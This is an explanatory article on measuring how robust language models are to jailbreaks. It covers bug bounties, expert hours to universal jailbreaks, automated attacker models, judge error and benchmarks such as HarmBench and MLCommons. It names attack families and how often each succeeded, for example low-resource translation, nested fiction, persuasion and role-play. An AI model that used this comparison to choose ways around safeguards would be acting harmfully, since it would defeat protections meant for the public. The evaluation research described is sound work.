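In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic has used bounties to test its constitutional classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In the first bounty, which Anthropic reported in early 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one.

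The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak it. Four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

These bounties are good evidence that the classifiers were hard for most people to beat, but weaker evidence about the best attackers. If the 183 participants were a random sample of people interested in jailbreaking and none of them succeeded, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.6% of such people could have succeeded with similar effort. The second bounty produced one universal jailbreak among 339 people, or 0.3%, which is well below that limit. A small specialist team might consist entirely of people from that 0.3%.

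Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found a range of vulnerabilities in the classifiers before and after deployment. The testers had access to several early versions, which most outsiders would not have had.

Another advantage of a bounty is that it defines success in advance. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes are hard to settle when the two sides haven't agreed on what counts as a jailbreak.

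### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

AISI uses its own experts and measures how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. It counts a jailbreak as strong if it reliably extracts prohibited information about as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

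The time needed to jailbreak some systems rose sharply. AISI tested two leading models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the earlier model took about 10 minutes of expert time, and the later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

The testers broke the earlier model with a publicly known technique, so the 10 minutes doesn't include the time someone spent discovering it. They had to invent a new technique for the later model. The fortyfold increase fairly describes what an attacker would have faced at the time, but it doesn't mean that the later model's weaknesses were intrinsically 40 times harder to discover.

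Chance also affects how long a search takes. As a simple model, suppose two systems are equally hard to break and the chance of success in the next minute never changes. The probability that one takes at least $r$ times as long as the other is then

$$\frac{2}{1+r}$$

If two systems were equally robust, luck alone would make one take at least twice as long to break as the other in about two-thirds of comparisons, but at least 40 times as long in only about 5%. Real searches are probably less erratic, because testers build on partial progress. The increase from 10 minutes to seven hours therefore probably reflects a real difference, but a change from six hours to seven would mean very little.

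The improvement was also uneven. In his December 2025 talk, Davies said that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies called expert time a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

AISI's results from 2026 don't clearly continue the trend. In April, its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

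The American think tank CNAS (2026) reports that AISI developed a single-turn jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. A single expert-hours figure would hide the difference in effort between getting one answer and getting sustained help with an attack.

AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's report by Penligent, a security company. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

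Safeguards may have kept improving after 2025, even though these figures don't show it. The 2026 results concern hacking, while the seven-hour result concerned biology, which developers have generally defended more heavily. The testers have also become better. Davies said that each time defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks. If defences became twice as hard to break while the testers became twice as fast, the measured time would stay the same.

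### When the attacker is another model

Expertise can also be built into software. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* reports jailbreaks that an attacker model produced in only one or two refinement steps, without a human expert. The person running such a method may need much less skill than the people who designed it.

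Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025). More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers that did better on social-science questions also tended to succeed more often, perhaps because many jailbreaks depend on persuasion.

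Tracking robustness over time with the same attacker model can be misleading. As the targets become more capable, the attacker becomes weaker relative to them, and its success rate may drop even if the safeguards are no better against current attackers. Changing the attacker each year avoids this but makes the scores harder to compare. Running both the old attacker and a new one on each target would help separate the effect of better safeguards from the effect of an outdated attacker.

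Against human attackers, the target's general capability seems to matter much less. AISI found that models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness in the 2025 competition. Dziemian and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation among 13 models ($r=-0.31$), which could easily be due to chance. AISI attributes most of the differences in robustness to how much effort companies put into their safeguards. It also points out that a more capable model can be easier to attack, for instance if it understands an encoded conversation that a weaker monitoring model cannot read.

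Human testers are still necessary, even when a developer has a lot of computing power. The *GPT-5.6* system card reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100 chip for about 80 years. AISI's experts still found universal jailbreaks in every testing round before launch. Some of the automated search may have come after those rounds, so the results don't directly compare people with software, but they are a good reason to use both.

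### The costs of relying on experts

Li and colleagues estimate that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks available in 2024, and they think this may be why most developers of defences had used only automated tests. Few people have both skill at jailbreaking and expertise in subjects such as virology, and those who do can test only a limited number of systems before launch.

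Skill also varies between testers. Li and colleagues gave all their testers the same training and used at least six for each defence, but the group's membership changed, and they acknowledge that skill may have varied. If one defence gets the two best testers, it will look weaker than the others. Assigning testers at random and having several people attack each system would reduce this problem but cost more.

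Expert tests are also hard to repeat. Testers use what they learned from breaking one system on the next, so even the same person's skill changes over time. Two good teams can also get different results. AISI broke both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, whereas FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that expert-guided attacks found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The teams may have had different access, tested different versions of the safeguards or applied different standards, so neither result shows that the other team was wrong.

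Testers can save their successful prompts and run them again. When Dziemian and colleagues did this, attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. But rerunning old prompts doesn't test whether an expert could find new attacks after the developer has blocked the old ones.

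## How much of a reported success rate comes from the judge and the choice of goals?

For both human and automated attacks, a judge has to decide whether each response counts as a success. An attack can have a high success rate without giving the attacker anything useful, because the judge mistook failures for successes or because the requests were harmless.

### How judges decide

The simplest judge is keyword matching, which searches a response for phrases that usually appear in refusals, such as an apology, and counts a success if it finds none. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it checks only whether the model seems to have refused, so gibberish or a change of subject counts as a success. Keyword matching can also miss a real success, for example when a model complies but adds that the activity is unethical.

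A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled responses to detect harmful ones. HarmBench includes one built on Llama 2 13B. A model judge is an ordinary chat model that the tester instructs to grade responses. It needs no fine-tuning, but its verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions and the choice of model.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a scoring method that measures how useful a response is to the attacker. A model judge decides whether the target refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the response is:

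$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the software rescales the two ratings from 1–5 to 0–1. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores $(0.75+0.5)/2=0.625$, while any refusal scores 0. A convincing answer can be wrong, so fluent instructions that would fail in practice can still score well.

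Souly and colleagues developed their method after failing to replicate an earlier paper's result, a 43% success rate on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Most of the responses they got were vacuous or incoherent.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" compared nine automated judges with human labellers on 1,361 responses, each scored from 0 to 1. Keyword matching overrated the responses by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT judge and the HarmBench classifier were within about 0.02 of the human average. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, keyword matching also tended to rank jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so a researcher who used it to find the best attack would often have picked a poor one.

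Attacks that prevent refusals often make the answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered the requests anyway. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. Newer models may handle strange prompts better, so the effect could be smaller today.

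### Eight attacks under three judges

An October 2026 study from the University of Oldenburg, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that the choice of judge could move an attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using 50 goals from AdvBench, an older collection of harmful requests. The judges were keyword matching, a classifier trained on human preferences between responses, and a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions, which counted a score above 0.5 as a success. The table gives the average share of goals achieved across the three models for five of the attacks.

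| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Refinement by a second model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target itself | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

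Translating requests into low-resource languages, which have relatively little text for models to learn from (such as Zulu and Hmong), ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under StrongREJECT-style scoring. When the researchers read one selected response from Vicuna for each goal, 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. Vicuna had probably treated the prompt as a translation task, and its answers contained no refusal for keyword matching to find.

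The judges differed in more than strictness. The classifier scored translation much higher than the StrongREJECT-style judge did, but it scored nested fiction at zero. Persuasion on Vicuna even scored higher under the StrongREJECT-style judge (100%) than under keyword matching (92%).

Changing the test procedure reversed another ranking under the same StrongREJECT-style judge. On Vicuna, the rewriting attack first ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and achieved 64% of goals, while nested fiction got one response per goal and achieved 32%. The researchers then cut rewriting to one search and gave nested fiction five responses, so each attack had at most five candidate responses. Rewriting fell to 16% and nested fiction rose to 66%. This doesn't show how much of the reversal came from the number of responses alone, because rewriting also had fewer starting points.

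The study has other limits. The models are small, and the researchers ran the full experiment only once. Nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels, and the same model also wrote prompts for the persuasion attack and guided the refinement attack, which may have favoured those two attacks. The attacks also had different budgets in the main comparison. The separate experiment, in which the researchers sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times, gives some informal support to the StrongREJECT-style scores. One author read the responses and put the success rate at about 42% of goals, much closer to that judge's 50% than to the classifier's 80%.

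### What judge errors do to the score

A short formula shows how a judge's mistakes affect the reported rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true attack success probability, meaning the chance that a response really meets the tester's definition of success. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it flags by mistake. With one response per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

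$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

They use it to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two targets and still make one look safer. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on both, so $\alpha=0.5$. On target A the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, and on target B it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30. It is right 80% of the time on each target, but the expected scores are

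$$\text{A: }0.76\times0.5+0.16\times0.5=46\%\qquad \text{B: }0.90\times0.5+0.30\times0.5=60\%$$

Target B seems 14 percentage points more vulnerable only because the judge makes different mistakes on its responses.

The distortion is worse for well-defended models. If attacks truly succeeded 1% of the time on both targets, the same judge would report about 17% for A and 31% for B, and nearly all of those successes would be false. A tester who knows the two error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

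$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This works only if the tester has measured the error rates on the same target and the same kind of attack.

Judges' error rates vary between real target models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that both their judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake on other models. In the same paper, an attack's success rate under a rule-based judge was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge it was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet, so the choice of judge changed which model appeared more robust.

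*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) compared the HarmBench classifier with a small version of StrongREJECT on about 5.3 million responses. The two judges' success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models, even though all four models were derived from Mistral 7B.

### Checking judges against people

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier and three small model judges with human verdicts on 596 responses. Three people labelled each response, and the majority called about 45% of the responses harmful. In the table, precision is the share of responses flagged by a judge that people also called harmful, and recall is the same as the TPR. The last column is calculated from precision, recall and the number of responses that people called harmful.

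| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

Depending on the judge, a paper could have reported a success rate anywhere from 3% to 53% for the same set of responses. Qwen2.5 7B was usually right when it flagged a response as harmful, but it missed more than four in five of the harmful responses, so a test with this judge would make almost any model look robust.

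Gao recommends multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision to remove false successes. For the HarmBench classifier, this gives about 44%, close to the human figure. For a judge that misses most harmful responses, the correction makes the estimate slightly less accurate, because it lowers a rate that was already far too low. Dividing by recall as well would fix this, but precision and recall must both be measured on responses similar to those in the test.

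The comparison probably favors the HarmBench classifier, because its developers assembled these responses to validate it. Gao also didn't tune the instructions for the model judges, and larger models might have done much better. The model judges were also easy to mislead, since harmless wording around a harmful response often changed their verdicts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to test four judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, on responses from four open models under several attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than chance. Agreement between the judges was not a reliable sign that they were right, since for some goals they were nearly unanimous but often wrong.

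However, people labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. This left out nearly all plain refusals, which are the easiest to score. The result is good evidence that judges struggle with difficult cases, but it doesn't mean half of all verdicts in an ordinary test are wrong.

A panel of three automated judges did much better in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), agreeing with human labels on 89.0% of 600 examples. The human labellers counted a response as a success only if it complied and was relevant to the attacker's goal. For requests that needed technical detail, it also had to be specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess its accuracy. The two audits used different judges and samples, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Disagreement of 11% is probably acceptable for telling a model that fails 20% of the time from one that fails 80% of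 the time, but it may be too high for measuring a true rate of 1%.

### Judges with different definitions of harm

Some disagreements between judges come from different definitions of success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 studies found through a search in June 2025. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to an existing model. Classifiers were the most common method, used in 39 studies, followed by model judges in 35, keyword matching in 14 and human annotation in 13. Some studies used more than one method.

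Wan and colleagues applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses, which came from a gradient-based attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3. By the researchers' own labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of goals on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, a difference that could easily be chance. The HarmBench classifier gave rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, which made Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI's moderation filter gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which made Llama 3 look more vulnerable.

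The HarmBench classifier and the moderation filter made errors for different reasons. Of the 16 successes on Llama 3 that the HarmBench classifier missed, 14 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The moderation filter processed only the response, without the request. Most of its false alarms on Llama 3 were refusals, many of which mentioned bombs or weapons.

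The ASR also depended on the cutoff for success. One model judge rated each response from 1 to 5. Counting a rating of 3 or more as a success gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only a 5, as some earlier studies had done, gave 1.3%.

Under all eight judges, a second attack, which disables refusal by altering the model's internals, beat the gradient-based attack by a wide margin, from 58 to 91 points depending on the judge and model. Readers can therefore trust a very large gap more than a gap of two or three points.

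One person labelled all the responses in this study, so the human figures are more a reference point than a final answer. Other researchers might also choose different labelling rules. For requests about weapons or hacking, a response counted as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even if they wouldn't work. For fake news, it had to be plausible enough to cause harm, so an obvious joke didn't count. A tester concerned only with whether the model obeys its rules might count the joke.

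### Many attempts magnify judge error

A small false-positive rate can become a large one when an attack gets many tries at each goal. The best-of-K formula applies to these errors too, if they are independent. For a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, the chance of at least one false success in 100 of them is

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\%$$

If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless responses as harmful, and its errors are independent, a tester who tries each of 200 goals once would expect to report about four successes even if the model never gave a harmful response. With 100 attempts per goal, and a goal counted as a success if any response is marked harmful, the tester would expect to report about 173.

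Judge errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If they cluster on certain goals, they affect fewer goals overall, so 87% is a high estimate for a judge with an average error rate of 2%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives an example in which Best-of-N, which repeatedly sends randomly altered requests, had the highest reported ASR of the attacks tested but the lowest after multiplication by the judge's precision. This correction makes sense if the attack stops at its first flagged response. It can lower the rate too much if the tester keeps several flagged responses for each goal, because only one of them has to be genuine. With a precision of 50% and independent errors, five flagged responses would include at least one real success 97% of the time.

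The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. Requiring two flags would not be enough in the earlier example, because about 60% of goals would still have at least two false successes. Beyer and colleagues suggest having people screen the apparent successes, particularly for attacks that make many attempts. Hughes and colleagues did this for their original Best-of-N results, so those figures are less likely to be inflated by false successes.

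Using a separate model to pick the most promising response before the judge scores it doesn't necessarily help. In the comparison of 392 responses with one, the researchers had trained that model in the same way as the judge, so it may have tended to pick the responses that the judge was most likely to wrongly count as successes.

### Goals that are not harmful

Even a perfect judge of compliance will give a misleading score if complying would do no harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 questions that Chu and colleagues wrote for JailbreakRadar, the comparison of 17 attacks. There are ten questions for each of 16 categories from AI companies' usage policies. On plain requests, the overall success rate ranged from 31% to 52% depending on the model, and it reached 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content.

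Some of the adult-content questions ask for tips on using adult dating apps or ask how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering them would not violate any reasonable reading of the companies' policies, but a model that answers is counted as unsafe.

The auditors also compared all ten questions about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would be clearly acceptable in two. Several questions begin with "Can you", which a model may reasonably interpret as asking about its abilities. Llama 3 treated one of these as if it concerned a marketing campaign and asked for more details. It refused the one request that clearly violated the policy.

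Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and concluded that the models were vulnerable despite OpenAI's explicit ban. The audit makes that conclusion hard to accept. The audit doesn't show how many of the 160 questions are harmless, because the auditors published a question-by-question assessment for only one category, and other readers might classify the borderline cases differently.

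Harmless goals also hide differences between models. Suppose 30% of the goals in a test are harmless and every model answers them. If one model complies with 5% of the harmful goals and another with 20%, their reported scores will be

$$0.3+0.7\times0.05=33.5\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3+0.7\times0.20=44\%$$

The second model is four times as likely to comply with a harmful request, but its score is only about 1.3 times as high.

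Comparisons between categories have a similar weakness. A higher success rate for adult content than for crime may only mean that the adult-content questions were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. The comparison would be more meaningful if each set matched what people ask a deployed model.

Older sets of goals have other flaws. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests were for bomb-making instructions, so one weakness could count many times. Another set included requests for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model presumably doesn't have. Such a goal can lower the reported success rate even when the model is willing to help, or raise it if the judge accepts an invented answer.

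Many tests also use too few goals to measure small differences. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 goals give a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%. This interval doesn't account for judge error or near-duplicate goals.

For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues selected 313 distinct requests that the leading models of the time refused when asked plainly. They chose questions with checkable answers that someone with internet access could write up within an hour, which makes the responses easier to score and safer to publish. Success on these goals is therefore weak evidence that a model would give an attacker dangerous information that is hard to find elsewhere.

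## How do standard attack suites work, and what do they miss?

When every study picks its own goals, attacks and judge, readers can't tell whether a better result comes from a safer model or an easier test. A standard attack suite fixes as many of those choices as possible, so that everyone runs the same test. Researchers first got this to work for image classifiers.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

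Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of the inflated results for image defences to poorly chosen attack settings and tests that relied on a single kind of attack. They combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a suite with no settings for the tester to choose. Two of the attacks follow the classifier's gradients and adjust their own step size, but they measure progress towards a wrong label differently. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth is a random search that needs only the classifier's output scores, so it still works when a defence obscures the gradients.

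The attacker may change each pixel only slightly, typically by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, so the correct label stays the same. AutoAttack reports robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly whichever attack it faces:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x_i$ is an image with correct label $y_i$, and $a(x_i)$ is the image after attack $a$. An image counts against the classifier if any of the four attacks results in a wrong label. The suite's union coverage is therefore 1 minus robust accuracy, which counts images the classifier already got wrong before any attack as successes.

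Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers that always give the same output for the same image. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 points for eight. One classifier, whose developers had reported 31% robust accuracy, kept an accuracy of 89% under one of the gradient attacks and fell to zero under the other.

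*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks. It excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random behaviour, or an optimisation loop that runs on every image, because these features tend to make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. This makes the rankings more reliable but shuts out any good defence that works in one of these ways. The software also flags results that may be unreliable. To stop developers from tailoring defences to the four attacks, the leaderboard accepts results from outsiders' adaptive attacks and lists the lowest known accuracy next to AutoAttack's figure.

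According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used standard benchmark for this kind of robustness. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, described it as a minimum test for new defences, not the strongest possible attack.

### Why text attacks are harder to standardise

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on image classifiers with attacks on language models. An image attacker works within a small, agreed limit on pixel changes, while a language model attacker may write anything. A successful attack on a language model is also harder to recognise, because a judge must decide whether the answer is harmful, whereas a wrong image label is easy to spot. Gradients are less useful for attacking language models because words can't change by tiny amounts.

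Many jailbreak studies test commercial models, which companies can change without notice, whereas image researchers mostly tested open models that stayed the same. Some of these commercial models became resistant to published gradient-based attacks soon after the attacks appeared. Schwinn and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether the company improved the model itself or added a filter.

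One way to check an attack on an image model is to remove the limit on pixel changes. The attacker can then swap in a different picture, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. In early 2025, automated jailbreaks often failed the equivalent check for text. They had no limit and the models were undefended, which suggested that tests using them overestimated robustness. The attacks that Nasr and colleagues published later that year were much stronger, but people still had to choose and adjust them for each defence.

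Results from combining attacks suggest that standard suites miss less for image classifiers than for language models. For many of the more robust image classifiers, running all four AutoAttack attacks lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points more than running the best one alone. If different methods keep finding the same weak images, there are probably few others to find within the allowed changes. On the language model Llama 3.1 8B, variants of a single encoding attack together achieved 43% of goals, while the best variant alone achieved 17%. Each variant missed most of the goals that the full set achieved, so a new variant would probably achieve more.

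Schwinn and colleagues recommend starting with simpler tests. For example, a developer could train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The tester would then know that a successful attack exists and could check for the key without a judge. They acknowledge the main objection, that progress on such a test may not carry over to real attacks. People discovered that putting a request in the past tense could jailbreak most leading models, which automated attacks had not revealed.

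### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

When Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench in early 2024, they found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks. With judges that search for refusal phrases, changing just the maximum response length could shift the attack success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes this length at 512 tokens.

HarmBench also fixes the goals, the judge and the software that runs the attacks. Of its 510 goals, 400 are text only and 110 include an image. A hundred of the text goals come with background material, such as a profile of the person to be deceived, to make them harder to achieve with a search engine. Developers of attacks and defences may tune their methods on 100 of the goals but not on the other 410. Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate judges on responses that might fool them, including ones that begin with a refusal and then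 comply, harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. Many of the judges used in earlier papers did badly.

They then ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defences. No attack worked well on every target, no defence stopped every attack, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. The targets date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are out of date. The comparison also collected only the most likely response to each prompt, so it did not measure how much an attacker can gain by repeating a prompt.

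Combining many kinds of harm into one score can also mislead. In HarmBench, 100 of the goals are to elicit copyrighted text. Schwinn and colleagues object that some developers never trained their models to withhold it, so a high score on these goals may reflect a design choice rather than a failure under attack.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) standardised a different part of the test by supplying 100 harmful goals in ten categories, fixed settings for the models, a judge, and working versions of five defences. It left the choice of attack open because a good attack may have to change for each defence. Researchers submit the exact prompts their attack produced and the level of access it needed, so anyone can rerun or study the prompts. Submitted attacks and defences may not use the benchmark's judge, since a method trained against the judge could learn to exploit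 its mistakes.

The first results showed how much such a benchmark depends on its strongest attack. The table gives the share of the 100 goals achieved.

| Attack | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular handwritten template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient-based search for a string | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Refinement by a second model | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
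| Handwritten template plus random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

Without the random search, Llama 2 would have seemed almost impossible to jailbreak. Chao and colleagues tested the defences by reusing prompts that had worked on the undefended models. They describe the results as a lower bound on the worst case, because the prompts weren't adapted to the defences.

The two benchmarks made studies easier to compare, but the field did not settle on one procedure. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, still found evaluations fragmented and too reliant on ASR. They also measured 13 attacks and five defences in several other ways, including how consistently an attack works and whether it transfers to other models. Their conclusions often differed from what ASR alone would suggest.

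### How the MLCommons benchmark works

MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety test, has developed its jailbreak benchmark in stages. Version 0.5, in October 2025, introduced the comparison between plain and disguised requests. Version 0.7, in February 2026, classified attacks but had no new test results. For version 1.0, in October 2026, MLCommons combined the comparison with the classification and ran the whole procedure on eight models.

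The classification sorts single-turn attacks by how they get around safeguards. It has eight categories, divided into 17 mechanisms, and each attack belongs to only one mechanism. Maple and colleagues took 12 attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, with at least one in every category. They later excluded the only attack in the "content framing and deception" category because of a problem with the judge, so the published results cover seven of the eight categories and at most 11 of the 17 mechanisms.

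Maple and colleagues chose the settings for each attack by trying documented variants on about 15 practice goals and three models, then keeping those with the highest success rates. This avoids testing with a needlessly weak version, but the chosen settings may suit those three models better than others. One of the three, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight models in the final test and had helped to write the prompts for one attack. The researchers found this overlap only after the run, and they say Qwen's score may look somewhat worse than it should, though removing that attack would not change its grade.

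The goals came from about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts. Maple and colleagues ran these on 12 models and kept the prompts that drew unsafe responses from at least two. For each of 11 types of harm, they took the 75 prompts that the most models had handled safely, and two people picked 24 that were short, clear and easy to disguise. This left 264 goals that most models refuse but some do not. The selection excludes any goal that all 12 models handled safely without a jailbreak, so the benchmark doesn't test whether jailbreaks work on the requests that models refuse most reliably.

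Each model receives every goal both plainly and in disguised form, with the same settings. An automated judge gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. For most types of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe. A response can therefore count as a successful jailbreak because it endorses something harmful, even if it would not help anyone do it.

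The main measure is the Resilience Gap, the fall in the share of safe responses under attack:

$$\text{Resilience Gap}=S_{\text{baseline}}-S_{\text{attack}}$$

where $S$ is the share of responses that the judge considers safe. Across the eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the gap was 7.57 percentage points.

The gap separates the effect of the attacks from a model's willingness to answer harmful requests without them. It doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. A model that goes from 2% unsafe responses to 20% under attack has a gap of 18 points, while one that goes from 25% to 30% has a gap of only five points but gives more harmful answers both with and without attacks. Maple and colleagues therefore base their grades on the unsafe rate and advise reading the gap together with the baseline.

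The effect of the attacks varied a lot between types of harm:

| Type of harm | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The requests that models refused most often when asked plainly had the largest gaps, which makes sense because attacks had more refusals to overcome. However, the baselines rest on few responses. The 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe responses out of 192, from 24 goals tested on eight models.

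The overall gap is also an average over attacks of very different strength. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the rate for plain requests. With only role-play attacks, the gap would be about 25 points instead of 7.57.

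A different attack set could have produced a very different result. Galisai and colleagues also started with AILuminate requests. Their literary and scholarly rewrites drew unsafe responses more than half the time, though on other models and with stricter judges.

Version 1.0 leaves out several kinds of attack, including multi-turn conversations, images, attacks on agents that use tools, and attacks that adapt to the target. Most of the successful human jailbreaks in the study by Li and colleagues used more than one turn. The benchmark also covers only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Maple and colleagues explain that the terms of commercial services may forbid this kind of testing, and that running open models lets them control who records the prompts.

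### Why three models did better under attack

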